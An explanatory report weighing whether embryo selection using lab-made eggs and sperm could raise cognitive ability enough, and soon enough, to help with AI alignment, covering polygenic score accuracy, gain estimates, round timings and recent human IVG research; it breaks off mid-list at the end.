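# Could embryo selection with lab-made eggs and sperm produce enhanced adults in time to affect AI risk?

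## What is the proposal, and which delays does it involve?

In vitro gametogenesis (IVG) means making eggs and sperm from stem cells in a laboratory. Scientists have done it in mice but not yet in people. If they succeed in people, a fertility clinic could create far more embryos for a couple than it can today, test the DNA of each, and choose the one with the best prospects for some trait to transfer to the womb. A small number of people who fear that advanced AI will end in catastrophe want to select for intelligence. They hope the children would grow up to solve AI safety problems that look too hard for today's researchers. But children take a long time to grow up and AI is advancing quickly, so the proposal depends heavily on timing.

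### Eggs, sperm and stem cells

Almost every cell in the body holds two copies of the genome, one from each parent. Eggs and sperm (gametes) hold only one. They form through meiosis, a type of cell division that shuffles the two copies and halves their number, so each gamete carries a different mixture. Fertilisation brings the number back to two by joining an egg and a sperm. Because of the shuffling, a couple's embryos differ genetically as siblings do, and embryo selection can use only this variation.

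In vitro gametogenesis (IVG) makes eggs and sperm from pluripotent stem cells, which have not yet specialised and can develop into any cell of the body. Embryos contain such cells from about four days after fertilisation. Biologists learned to derive them from embryos in 1998, and in 2007 learned to return ordinary adult cells, such as skin cells, to the same state (Fovargue, O'Donovan, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025, *In vitro gametogenesis*). IVG can start from either source. The laboratory turns the pluripotent cells into germ cells, which can only become eggs or sperm, and then has to take them through meiosis to maturity.

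In the body, germ cells take years to become mature eggs or sperm. They appear around the third week of gestation. In females, they begin meiosis in the developing ovary, pause, and finish only after puberty. Supporting cells in the ovary or testis surround them throughout, so a laboratory must provide a substitute for those cells too. The whole process works in the laboratory with mouse cells, but the yield is low. When researchers made eggs from male mouse cells in 2023, just over 1 per cent of the resulting embryos became pups. With human cells, researchers have produced only immature precursors of eggs and sperm.

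Ordinary IVF needs none of this, but it is limited by the supply of eggs. A woman has three to four weeks of daily injections, scans and blood tests, then surgery, to produce roughly a dozen eggs, and fewer usable embryos. With IVG she would give a blood or skin sample instead. Because pluripotent cells multiply in culture, the number of eggs would depend on the laboratory's capacity and hardly at all on her ovaries. According to the National Academies' *In Vitro–Derived Human Gametes as a Reproductive Technology* (2023), the record of an American workshop, IVG would produce very large numbers of embryos without surgical egg collection. Most of the field is interested in IVG mainly because it could let people who cannot produce eggs or sperm have genetic children. A few people outside the field have proposed using it to select for intelligence.

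### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection means testing the DNA of several embryos and choosing which to transfer to the womb. Quillette's *Embryo selection* (2025) describes the procedure currently offered to paying customers. The clinic grows each embryo for some days, until it has 70 to 200 cells, then removes five or ten cells from the outer layer, which will become the placenta. It freezes the embryos and sends the samples to a testing company, which takes two to four weeks to return the raw DNA data. A second company turns the data into predictions, which the parents use to choose among the embryos.

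For a disease with a single faulty gene, the prediction is a matter of looking for the fault. Intelligence has no such gene. Thousands of DNA variants each nudge it up or down by a tiny amount, and a polygenic score adds the nudges together:

score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

Here x₁ is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of the first variant in the embryo, and b₁ is the average difference in the trait associated with each copy. Researchers estimate the b values by comparing the DNA and test results of very large numbers of people. The score captures only part of the genetic influence and none of the influence of upbringing or luck. An embryo that scores higher than its siblings therefore has a higher expected ability, but the resulting person's actual ability could be well above or below that. In this report, an "enhanced" person is someone whose expected cognitive ability was raised by selection,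 which does not imply that they are a better person.

Selection also differs from gene editing because it doesn't change an embryo's DNA. It only picks among embryos with the gene combinations that meiosis happened to produce. American parents can already buy embryo selection. Ghirardi, Van Hootegem and Harden wrote in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026 that screening for behavioural traits is no longer speculative, according to an excerpt on the Center for Genetics and Society's *Choosing Babies* page. British law allows embryo testing only for serious medical conditions.

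Choosing once among one couple's embryos is single-round selection, whether the couple has five embryos or five hundred. IVG would make the five hundred possible, but the gain rises ever more slowly as the number grows, and the best embryo can contain only what its two parents carry. Iterated embryo selection is the attempt to get past that limit. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reprints the recipe that Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave for it:

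1. Test a number of embryos and keep those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which should mature within six months.
3. Cross these eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until large genetic changes have built up, and only then transfer an embryo to a womb.

Each cycle produces a new generation of human embryos without a birth. The six-month figure is an assumption, since nobody has yet made a mature human egg this way.

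The procedure would create unusual family trees. Fovargue and colleagues describe a case with one extra generation. Four adults form two couples, and each couple makes an embryo. A laboratory derives eggs from one embryo and sperm from the other and combines them into a third, which becomes a child. The four adults are the child's genetic grandparents, and its genetic parents are two embryos that never became people. More rounds would add more generations between the child and the adults. They would also raise the risk of inbreeding, which is harmful because relatives tend to carry the same harmful recessive variants. Shulman and Bostrom therefore called for either a large pool of starting donors or giving up some selective power to remove those variants. They also expected the loss of ordinary kinship between parent and child to deter some families.

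### Where the idea came from

Gwern's *History of Iterated Embryo Selection* traces the idea to cattle breeding, starting with a 1989 proposal by Betteridge and colleagues to fertilise eggs taken from unborn calves, which would have shortened the wait between generations. In 1991 Georges and Massey added selection by genetic markers and called the result "velogenetics". In 1998 Haley and Visscher proposed removing the need for calves between rounds of selection by selecting among cell cultures, inducing meiosis in them, fertilising, and selecting again. Almost everyone forgot this proposal, which they had named "whizzogenetics".

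Shulman (2009), apparently unaware of the cattle literature, described the same loop for humans and gave it its present name in *What is multi-generational in vitro embryo selection?* The text was a help page on The Uncertain Future, a forecasting website that asked visitors to estimate the probabilities of various technologies, including human-level AI. It presented the proposal as a combination of IVF (in use since 1978), embryo testing (in use since 1990) and artificial gametes (which did not exist for humans). The bioethicist Sparrow (2013) arrived at the idea independently in *In vitro eugenics*, and livestock researchers proposed it again in 2018. These separate inventions suggest that the idea is obvious to anybody who knows both stem cells and selective breeding, but they are not evidence that it will work in people.

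Most readers met the idea through *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014). Shulman and Bostrom judged that the effects of ordinary embryo selection over fifty years might be significant but would probably not be drastic, whereas stem-cell gametes could allow very large changes. The idea was linked to AI from the start. Shulman had worked on the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation devoted to the dangers of advanced AI. In its announcement, *New Paper* (2013), MIRI suggested that iterated selection might be one of only two ways to amplify human intelligence enough to shift the odds of a good outcome from AI this century. The other was whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer.

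Interest has grown since. According to Mother Jones (2026), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen founded the Berkeley Genomics Project in late 2024 to advocate editing the genes of human embryos, which every developed country prohibits or tightly restricts. He treats editing and repeated selection as alternative ways to reach the same goal. A forum post, *SFF's HSEE grant round*, invites scientists with projects in human intelligence amplification to seek funding, and lists reproductive genetics among the eligible fields.

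### From capable people to lower risk

Supporters hope that selection will produce more people of exceptional ability, and that some of them will do better work on alignment than anyone can now. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or humanity intend. Better alignment research would then lower the chance of catastrophe.

*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the reasoning behind the middle link. It argues that alignment is probably solvable in principle, but that humanity may get only one real attempt and present researchers are not good enough to succeed. People a step or two beyond Einstein might notice their own blind spots in time and, unlike a machine, would start out with recognisably human motives. The page adds that abler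 people might also help without solving alignment, by designing better treaties and institutions, or by speeding up medicine and science enough to remove the excuse for rushing to build superhuman AI.

In an *FAQ* on whether AI will come too soon for his project, Benson-Tilsen explains why he accepts a route that requires waiting for children to grow up, rather than trying to make adults smarter. He argues that the billions of people alive already amount to an experiment on which genes are associated with intelligence, whereas nobody has a method for enhancing adult brains with strong reason to think it would work, and each trial of one would take months or years. He says he would probably switch to working on adults if a crash programme for that existed.

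None of the three links is secure, and some of the doubts come from the proposal's supporters. MIRI said in its announcement that it was unclear whether iterated selection would help or hurt, since smarter people might speed up building AI more than making it safe. Benson-Tilsen, blogging as tsvibt (2025), asked for counterarguments on the same point in *HIA and X-risk part 1* and said he might talk himself out of the work. The outside critic Beren (2025) gives his conclusion in his title, *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*.

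The most common objection is that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, will arrive before the children have grown up. The reply is that nobody knows when it will arrive.

### The arrival date

To compare the two clocks one needs a definite date on the biological side. Let the arrival date be the year in which a stated number N of enhanced people are old enough to do research. Add up the births of enhanced children, year by year, until the running total reaches N. Then add the years that a child needs to grow up and train:

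arrival date = year in which cumulative births reach N + years of growing up and training

Suppose, for example, that N is 1,000 and clinics deliver 50 enhanced babies in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 600 in the fourth. The total rises from 650 to 1,250 in the fourth year, so the years needed for growing up are counted from then rather than from the first birth.

A good deal depends on N. Somebody who thinks that one genius could crack alignment will set it low and get an early date. Benson-Tilsen's argument pushes it up: he expects that wisdom, creativity, persistence and sanity will be even harder to amplify than intelligence, so they would have to turn up by chance, and chance needs large numbers. Few enhanced people would choose AI research in any case. The date also shifts with what counts as enhanced. If a small gain from ordinary IVF is enough, births have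 already begun. If only the products of iterated selection qualify, four delays stand between the present and the Nth birth:

- **Laboratory research.** Somebody has to make mature human eggs and sperm from stem cells, with meiosis intact.
- **Safety testing and approval.** Adult body cells pick up more mutations than germ cells do, so a child could inherit faults from the starting material. Researchers need tests for the quality of lab-made gametes, more animal work, probably the study of human embryos, and in the end trials. Some countries must also change their laws: Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, confirms that the law there currently forbids clinical use.
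- **Repeated selection.** This delay is the number of rounds multiplied by the length of a round. Single-round selection avoids it.
- **Scaling.** Between the first birth and the Nth come the training of clinics, the fall in price and the willingness of parents.

These delays can partly overlap. Statistical geneticists can improve polygenic scores while cell biologists work on meiosis. Governments can write rules before there is anything to regulate, and the HFEA has welcomed a 2026 report in which the Regulatory Horizons Council, a body that advises the British government, argues for doing so. Where the law permits, a laboratory could run its rounds of selection while approval is pending, since only embryos from the last round need to be implanted.

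That last overlap could easily be lost, because a regulator might well refuse to consider embryos produced through several generations in the laboratory until children from plain IVG had proved healthy. Fovargue and colleagues note that nobody has yet examined the effects on later generations, even in mice. Such caution would make the delays run one after another again. It would also slow scaling if clinics had to limit their numbers while doctors monitored the first children.

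More money would shorten some delays more than others. It can pay for more laboratories attempting the same step, larger trials, more clinics and more lines of embryos. It does less to speed up any single line, because the second round cannot begin until the first has yielded eggs and sperm. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that iterated selection has an advantage in scaling, because one programme could supply embryos to a great many families and so spread its fixed costs over many children.

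More money can't shorten childhood, unlike the other delays. Scaling and childhood overlap, because early cohorts grow up while later ones are still being conceived, but every child still needs the full time to grow up after birth. Even if research, approval, selection and scaling took no time, enhanced adults would still be a whole childhood and an education away.

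## How much could embryo selection with lab-made eggs and sperm raise cognitive ability?

The gain from embryo selection depends on how many embryos a couple has, how widely the embryos' polygenic scores vary, and how well differences in score predict differences in ability. IVG would change only the number of embryos.

### Choosing once

Psychologists scale IQ tests so that the population averages 100 points with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. About two people in three fall within one standard deviation of the average. The expected gain from picking the highest-scoring of n embryos is then

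gain = m(n) × 0.71 × r × 15

Here m(n) is how far, on average, the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, in standard deviations. For ten draws it is 1.54. The factor of 0.71 is needed because one couple's embryos differ less than strangers do. Roughly half the genetic variance in a population is within families. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the standard deviation of scores among siblings is about √½, or 0.71, times that of the population. The last term, r, is the direct effect of the score, which is how many standard deviations of ability go with one standard deviation of score when researchers compare siblings.

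A common working value for r, 0.4, comes from *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, a book-length survey hosted by the Berkeley Genomics Project. Its author acknowledges not having evaluated the research on IQ scores. At this value, the spread among siblings that selection can use is 0.4 × 15 × 0.71, or 4.2 IQ points. The best of 10 embryos would have an expected IQ 6.5 points above that of a randomly chosen sibling. The expected advantage would be 10.6 points for the best of 100 and 13.8 points for the best of 1,000.

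A hundredfold increase in embryos, from 10 to 1,000, only about doubles the gain. If a couple already has 10 embryos, an eleventh has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all of them. If they have 1,000, the next has a 1 in 1,001 chance, and if it does score highest, the improvement will probably be smaller. (For large n, m(n) grows very slowly, roughly as the square root of 2 ln n.) The clinic also has to test every embryo. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the price of each extra test at about $200 in 2016. At that price, going from 100 embryos to 1,000 would cost $180,000 for about 3 more points, and Gwern expected most of the economic benefit to run out somewhere in the hundreds of embryos.

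Ordinary IVF produces a smaller gain than the formula predicts, because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Using the scores available in 2016, Gwern calculated a gain of about 3 points if the best of 10 embryos could always be used. When he modelled the losses in two groups of patients, the gain fell to 0.39 points in one and 0.68 in the other. IVG's advantage over ordinary IVF would be larger than the formula suggests, because with hundreds of embryos the second and third best are almost as good as the best, so losing the best one would reduce the gain very little.

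These gains are averages, measured against the child the same parents would otherwise have had. If siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of around 10 points, a child selected as the best of 10 embryos would still have a lower IQ than a randomly chosen sibling roughly one time in three.

### Why the best-known figures are higher

Shulman and Bostrom's 2014 table gives much larger gains of 11.5 points for the best of 10, 18.8 for the best of 100 and 24.3 for the best of 1,000. They simulated 10 million couples, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children*, and assumed a spread among siblings of 7.5 IQ points. The formula above gives all three figures when 7.5 replaces 4.2, so their arithmetic is fine.

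The difference comes entirely from the 7.5, which equals 0.71 × 0.71 × 15 and so implies an r of 0.71. That would be the direct effect of a perfect score, one that captured every additive genetic influence on a trait for which genes account for half the variance. The table therefore shows what selection could do with such a score. The blog post calls 7.5 conservative because siblings' IQs typically have a standard deviation of between 7 and 11 points. It may well be conservative about how much siblings differ, but it isn't conservative about how well a score can predict those differences.

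Genetic scores may never become that accurate with the usual data. Most use common DNA variants, which Gwern estimated could explain about a third of the variance in existing intelligence test results. Choosing the best of 10 embryos with a score that captured all of that information would add about 9 IQ points.

### What researchers find when they compare siblings

*What do polygenic scores really predict*, from King's College London, points out that most research on polygenic scores compares unrelated people. This can make a score look more useful for choosing embryos than it is. People with high scores tend to have parents with high scores, who may also give them books and good schools, so a score's apparent effect can partly reflect upbringing. Couples also tend to resemble each other in education, and ancestry varies with social class. None of this helps in choosing among embryos with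 the same parents. Siblings are the right comparison because the differences in their DNA arise randomly during meiosis.

The most favourable result comes from Herasight, a company that sells embryo testing. In *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, its employees tested their own genetic score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large research database of British volunteers. Across unrelated people, a genetic score one standard deviation higher was associated with a result 0.406 standard deviations higher on a reasoning test. Between siblings, the figure was slightly lower, at 0.355. The company found similar results in 736 pairs of American siblings aged 9 and 10.

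The British test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so luck affects the results. Because genes don't influence lucky guesses, a noisy test makes a genetic score look less predictive of ability than it is. After correcting for this in both samples, the company estimated a direct effect of 0.448. The correction is standard, and the corrected figure is the right one for parents who care more about ability than test results, but it depends on an estimate of how noisy the tests are.

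Researchers at King's College London found a much less favourable result in *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence, cognitive abilities*. They studied fraternal twins born in England and Wales between 1994 and 1996, who differ genetically as ordinary siblings do but are the same age. The full sample had 3,306 pairs, but the analyses of general cognitive ability used about 1,060 on average. The researchers built their score from published results, after removing the twins' own data. Between twins, the score's direct effect was 0.12 in childhood, 0.13 in adolescence and 0.15 in adulthood, about half of what the same score achieved among unrelated people. For adult height, the figures were 0.53 between twins and 0.61 among unrelated people, so comparing twins doesn't weaken prediction this much for every trait.

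Test noise can't explain the gap between the two studies. Even if the twins' tests were as unreliable as the 13-question British one, correcting for that would raise 0.15 only to about 0.19. Herasight's score predicts better among unrelated people, which accounts for part of the gap, and its accuracy also drops far less when siblings are compared. The company may have built a better score, but its employees own shares, and it keeps its method secret, so outsiders can't rebuild the score to check it. An independent test on siblings whose data the company has never seen would do more to settle whether the score is better than further argument would.

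The table shows how much depends on this. The middle column uses the conventional 0.4, which lies between Herasight's raw and corrected estimates.

| Embryos to choose from | Direct effect 0.15 (adult twins) | Direct effect 0.4 | Shulman and Bostrom's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 points | 6.5 points | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 10.6 points | 18.8 points |
| 1,000 | 5.2 points | 13.8 points | 24.3 points |

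If the twin study is the better guide, choosing among 1,000 lab-made embryos would gain less than Herasight's figures imply for 10.

According to *How to Make Superbabies*, a post by the co-founder of a gene-editing company, a start-up called Heliospect has offered parents an expected gain of 3 to 7 points from embryo selection. The formula gives about the same range for 3 to 12 embryos when r is 0.4, so the offer is realistic only if the optimistic estimates are right.

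The scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the volunteers who supplied the data, who were mostly white Europeans. Herasight reports in a preprint that its score kept 64 per cent of its predictive strength among African American children, which would shrink a gain of 6.5 points to about 4. The loss was smaller among Hispanic American children and at least as large among East Asian American children, though that last group had only 136 children.

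### Repeating the selection

Iterated embryo selection gets past the diminishing returns because each round starts from a new average. Suppose two unrelated couples have 10 embryos each. The laboratory chooses the best embryo from each couple, with an expected gain of 6.5 points for each. It then derives eggs from one and sperm from the other and combines them into 10 new embryos. These have an average gain of 6.5 points before selection, because children on average fall midway between their parents. Meiosis has also reshuffled the DNA, so the new embryos differ from one another about as much as ordinary siblings do. Selecting the best of them adds an expected 6.5 points, for a total of 13.

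That took 30 embryos. To gain 13 points in a single round, a couple would need nearly 600.

If the gain did not shrink from round to round, five rounds would add about 33 IQ points and ten rounds about 65. The totals would be 58 and 115 with Shulman and Bostrom's wider spread, and 12 and 24 with the adult twin estimate. Writers on the subject usually have the higher figures in mind. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* mentions a theoretical gain of several standard deviations, each worth 15 IQ points, and a possible path to superintelligence.

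The gains would shrink for several reasons. One is that selection uses up the variation it works on. If a fraction p of the copies of a variant in a breeding pool are the favourable version, and each favourable copy adds b to the score, that variant contributes 2p(1−p)b² to the score's variance. When p rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the contribution falls by nearly two-thirds. Once every embryo carries two favourable copies, the embryos no longer differ at that variant.

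Selection also eliminates some helpful variants by accident. Meiosis passes on DNA in long stretches, so an unhelpful version of one gene can be inherited along with helpful versions of its neighbours. The more strongly a laboratory selects in each round, the more helpful variants it permanently loses. Gwern describes this as a trade-off between the speed of the gains and their final total. Recombination also makes the polygenic score less accurate, because many variants in the score are only markers that lie near the DNA affecting the trait, and each generation breaks some of those associations.

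No one knows how fast the gains would shrink. If each round yielded 10 per cent less than the one before, five rounds would give 27 points and ten would give 43. If each yielded 20 per cent less, five rounds would give 22 points and ten would give 29, so the last five would add only 7.

A larger pool of founders slows the losses, but the number needed grows quickly. To ensure that no embryo has related parents, two rounds need 4 founders, five rounds need 32 and ten rounds need 1,024. After five rounds each founder would contribute about 3 per cent of the child's DNA, so the people raising the child might be hardly more related to it than to a stranger's child. One more generation with the intended parents' own cells would restore the family resemblance but would undo most of the gain. Gwern also guessed that the first such embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million to produce,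 so a custom programme for every couple looks unlikely.

### How long each round would take

Nobody has completed a round with human cells, so the time it would take has to be estimated step by step. Growing and testing the embryos currently takes three to five weeks. The laboratory then has to derive stem cells and turn them into germ cells. A natural embryo forms germ cells by about its third week.

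Maturing the eggs and sperm takes up most of each round. In men, sperm take a little over two months to develop from their stem cells. In women, a resting follicle, the small sac that holds an immature egg, grows for several months before it releases the egg. Shulman and Bostrom's assumption of six months or less for lab-made eggs and sperm is reasonable as a target, though rather quick for eggs. Growing and testing the embryos and doing the stem cell work bring a full round to about eight months. If culture is slow, or laboratories have to repeat failed attempts, a year is just as plausible.

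| Length of a round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 8 months | 3.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 12 months | 5 years | 10 years |

A programme could save one round of maturation by starting with embryos from ordinary IVF. Some writers hope to go much faster. Gwern mentions a dozen generations and, elsewhere in the same discussion, a total of perhaps a year. Together, these figures allow about a month per generation, and DNA testing alone could currently take that long.

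Researchers at Harvard may have found a way to shorten a round of selection. In the Wyss Institute's *Recapitulating egg and sperm development in the dish*, Merrick Pierson Smela describes activating combinations of genes that make stem cells begin meiosis directly, without first becoming the precursors from which eggs and sperm normally arise. But the precursor stage is when germ cells in the body do much of the resetting of the chemical marks that control which genes are active, so a laboratory would have to reset those marks in some other way.

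### Two rival methods

Some advocates prefer methods that don't need a new generation of embryos for every step. One of these, chromosome selection, would build a genome from the best-scoring chromosomes. In an embryo, the good and bad chromosomes largely cancel out, and the clinic has to accept or reject the whole set. Choosing chromosomes individually avoids this cancelling. Gwern estimates that selecting before the embryo stage could add about two standard deviations, or 30 IQ points. Nobody yet knows how to read a sperm's DNA without destroying the sperm, or how to move whole chromosomes between cells reliably.

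In repeated editing, scientists would change a few letters of DNA in stem cells, check the results, grow the undamaged cells and edit again. *How to Make Superbabies* claims that 500 edits would add about 50 points, compared with 12 from choosing among 500 embryos. Each edit would add about a tenth of a point, and would add nothing if geneticists had mistaken a marker for the variant that causes the effect. This mistake matters less for selection, because an embryo chosen for a marker also has the stretch of DNA around it. Current techniques allow perhaps five edits in a new embryo, so making hundreds would require stem cells that can survive many rounds of editing and still produce a healthy child.

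### Far outside the range of the data

Predicting a gain of 6.5 points from one round is a modest extrapolation, but predicting 65 points from ten rounds assumes that the polygenic score still predicts ability far beyond the range seen in people. Choosing the best of 10 embryos raises the score by 1.54 × 0.71, or about 1.1 standard deviations of the population. If the gains don't diminish, five rounds raise it by 5.4 standard deviations, a level that roughly one person in 40 million reaches naturally, and ten rounds raise it by nearly 11, which no human has ever come close to. Herasight's British sibling sample had about 9,000 people, so hardly any of them can have scored more than 4 standard deviations from the average.

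The calculation assumes that the effects of thousands of variants add up linearly, even far beyond the normal range. Within the normal range, they seem to. The King's College researchers added a squared term to their model to test whether the relationship between score and ability curves, and found no sign that it does for cognitive traits. But variants that help separately might still interfere with one another in someone who carried nearly all of them.

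Advocates respond with the example of broiler chickens. *How to Make Superbabies* points out that breeders have raised the birds' weight by about 40 standard deviations over their wild ancestors, mostly by combining variants that already existed. This is good evidence that a species can carry far more usable variation than any one member displays, but weaker evidence that the result in humans would be a healthy and brilliant person. Modern broilers are not especially healthy, which the article attributes to breeders caring about health only as far as it affected productivity.

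Chicken breeders could also weigh the grown birds in every generation, see which ones were lame, and correct course. Iterated selection in the laboratory is fast because it doesn't wait for each generation to grow up, but this means a programme could run ten rounds on the same score and discover its mistakes only when the children grew up. The superbabies post concedes that breeders had this advantage, and recommends that the first generation of enhanced people stay close to the limits of natural human variation.

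Genes that affect several traits make these mistakes more likely. A variant might raise both test results and the risk of some illness, and a small side effect in one round could become a large one after ten. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring. In Herasight's sibling data, higher scores went with better self-reported health and a lower risk of several heart and metabolic diseases, but these data again come from people within the normal range. *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, written by an advocate, predicts severe physiological problems if anyone pushes IQ too high, and says that iterated methods could reach the limit of what is safe.

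Selecting for health at the same time is a good partial answer to this objection. It reduces the IQ gain less than one might expect, because selection on independent traits combines like the sides of a right-angled triangle: the squares of the shifts in each trait add up to the square of the total. The survey gives the example of a genome 5 standard deviations above average on a combined score. If all the selection is for intelligence and r is 0.4, the gain is 30 IQ points. Selecting for 4 standard deviations on intelligence instead gives 24 points and leaves room (25 − 16 = 9) to shift three health traits by 1.7 standard deviations each on their own scores. If those scores have an r of 0.3, each trait improves by about half a standard deviation. Giving up six IQ points therefore provides substantial protection, but only against illnesses that geneticists know how to predict.

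Cell culture adds risks unrelated to the score. Cells mutate as they divide, and some mutations that help them thrive in a dish can also cause cancer. Many laboratory stem cell lines already carry such mutations. Natural reproduction also eliminates many faulty germ cells, and a laboratory would skip some of those filters. If each round left an undetected fault in 5 per cent of lines, about 40 per cent would have at least one after ten rounds. Advocates answer that laboratories can sequence the cells in every round and discard damaged lines, which should work for most mutations.

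It would not work for faults in the chemical marks on the DNA, which ordinary sequencing doesn't detect. Eggs and sperm carry different marks, and a healthy embryo needs both sets. Wrong marks can be fatal in cloned animals. The same survey cites a finding that 42 per cent of cloned calves died between delivery and 150 days of age. It also cites a 2006 experiment in which researchers fertilised mouse eggs with sperm-like cells made from stem cells. The pups that survived birth died between five days and five months later. The author worries about a method good enough to produce a live birth but not a healthy child. In principle each round wipes and rewrites the marks, so errors need not build up as mutations do. But scientists have not agreed on a test for whether a lab-made egg has the right marks, and without one a laboratory couldn't tell whether a round had left errors in them.

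Researchers could test parts of the process before anyone tries for a birth. Sparrow (2013) suggested using repeated laboratory generations to study inherited disorders and to produce cell lines for medicine, and the survey recommends trials in other primates. These tests could reveal faults in the cells and in early development, but not whether a person with a record-high score for human intelligence would think better than one with a high score.

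Advocates also point out that a programme could start with two rounds instead of ten and add more as confidence grew. Two rounds would raise the score by 2.2 standard deviations, to a level that about one person in 70 reaches without selection. The expected gain would be 13 points if r is 0.4 and about 5 if the twin study is right. However, anyone who wants to see how the first group turns out as adults before adding rounds will have to wait for them to grow up.

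## When could the first children be born from lab-made eggs or sperm?

Selection among hundreds of embryos can't start until somebody makes a usable human egg from stem cells, and nobody had shown they could do this by the end of 2026. A Californian start-up says it has grown human eggs to about the stage they reach in the ovaries of an unborn girl. Researchers in Pennsylvania have taken the precursors of human sperm to the start of meiosis. A birth would need several more laboratory steps, then safety studies, then a country that allows it.

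### Mice

In 2016 the Japanese biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi and his colleagues turned mouse skin cells into stem cells, and the stem cells into eggs. Pups born from these eggs lived normal lifespans and had healthy pups of their own, according to *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026), an announcement by Conception, a Californian start-up that counts Hayashi as a collaborator.

Lab-made mouse eggs rarely produce pups. *Considerations for the future of in vitro gametogenesis in fertility care*, by Landecker and Clark, explains that researchers had to transfer hundreds of embryos into many female mice to get a very small number of pups. Some eggs had not fully reset the chemical marks on their DNA, some had made errors in meiosis, and some failed to fertilise.

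A low yield would hurt selection more than ordinary fertility treatment. Suppose a laboratory makes 500 embryos and only 1 in 100, or five in total, could become a child, which is close to the rate for eggs made from male mouse cells. If doctors can identify those five, then at a direct effect of 0.4, choosing the best-scoring one gains about 5 IQ points, compared with about 13 for choosing among 500 healthy embryos. If doctors can't identify them, the top-scoring embryo will fail 99 times out of 100.

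It would be hard to tell which embryos are healthy. Landecker and Clark point out that neither chromosome screening nor computer grading of an embryo's appearance has improved results in IVF clinics. They also put the miscarriage rate above 90 per cent for IVG embryos that looked healthy. That figure presumably comes from animals, since nobody has reported transferring a human IVG embryo to a womb.

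### Human eggs

The Californian company turned some of the cells in a blood sample into stem cells, and the stem cells into germ cells and the helper cells of an ovary. Together these formed small balls of tissue, which the company calls mini-ovaries, and some of the germ cells began meiosis. According to the company's account, reprinted in *Conception Grows First Early Human Eggs From Stem Cells* (Langtree, 2026), the cells then switched on genes for egg growth and for the egg's protective shell, and formed follicles, each with one early egg inside a single layer of helper cells.

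If the claim holds up, it is a real advance. In the published human research that Landecker and Clark review, germ cells reached only an earlier stage after about four months, and they needed support cells from mouse embryos to do so. According to the National Academies workshop record, Hayashi had said it was essential to make both germ cells and support cells from stem cells. The company says it has now done both with human cells.

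However, it announced the result on its own website, with microscope images but no scientific paper, so outsiders can't check how many cells got that far or whether their chromosomes were normal. Landecker and Clark complain that commercial investment has made the field less open about who funds the work and what gets published.

The eggs are also a long way from usable. They still have to grow to the size at which an IVF doctor would collect them. The company calls this step "quite doable" because it has managed it with donated human tissue. But Smithsonian Magazine's *Researchers Mature Human Eggs in the Lab for the First Time* describes an earlier attempt by other scientists, also with ovarian tissue, in which the eggs looked mature but had cast off their spare chromosomes in packets at least twice the normal size. The Kyoto biologist Mitinori Saitou called them clearly abnormal. While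 an egg grows in the body, it also acquires most of its female pattern of chemical marks, so a follicle of the right size could still contain a faulty egg.

In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University tried a method that skips the ovary. The researchers replaced the nucleus of donated human eggs with that of a skin cell, then made each egg discard half of the skin cell's chromosomes. They produced 82 eggs this way and fertilised them with sperm. About 9 per cent survived for six days and became blastocysts, the stage at which clinics usually transfer an embryo, according to HealthDay's *Scientists grow egg cells from human skin in new study*. Every embryo had chromosome errors. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Scimex's *Human eggs made from skin cells can be fertilised*, calls the method only a proof of concept. In Science News' *Scientists made human egg cells from skin cells*,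 Hayashi said it was too inefficient and risky for clinics to use now.

Landecker and Clark think this method is closer to the clinic than eggs from stem cells, because it takes less than a day. But even if it worked perfectly, it wouldn't help with embryo selection, because each new egg uses up a donated one and the number of embryos doesn't rise. A child born this way might be widely reported as the first from IVG without bringing large-scale selection any nearer.

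### Human sperm

The Pennsylvania team turned adult cells from people and rhesus macaques into cells that normally develop into sperm. It combined these with supporting cells from developing mouse testes and transplanted the mixture into live mice. EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* reports that the cells became spermatogonia, the stem cells from which a testis makes sperm, and that some began meiosis, but none matured. Penn Today's *New Penn Vet research moves science closer to a solution* (2026), from the university's own news service, calls this the furthest anyone has got towards making functional human sperm in the laboratory.

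Three months earlier, the Utah company Paterna Biosciences (2026) had made a much stronger claim, that it had grown functional human sperm entirely outside the body and used them to fertilise eggs and form embryos. The two claims are easier to reconcile because Paterna started with stem cells from a man's testicle rather than with skin or blood cells. These stem cells had already completed most of the development that IVG has to reproduce.

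The company had also published no paper, and no other laboratory had verified its claim, according to Reader.gr's *Κατάφεραν το αδύνατο;*. A French company, Kallistem, made similar claims some years ago, and nobody clearly confirmed those either, according to GeekWeek's *Ludzkie plemniki z laboratorium?*. Delange (2026) calls commercialisation of the technique premature in the title of *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis*.

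If both results are sound, a laboratory might use the Pennsylvania method to turn skin cells into spermatogonia and the Utah method to turn those into sperm. It would first have to replace the live mice, since a clinic is unlikely to use human sperm precursors grown inside another animal.

Lab-made sperm matter less to the proposal than lab-made eggs. Men already produce millions of sperm, so making more in a lab would not give a couple more embryos. Lab-made sperm would be essential only for repeated selection.

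### The missing steps

To turn the early eggs into a child, researchers still have to:

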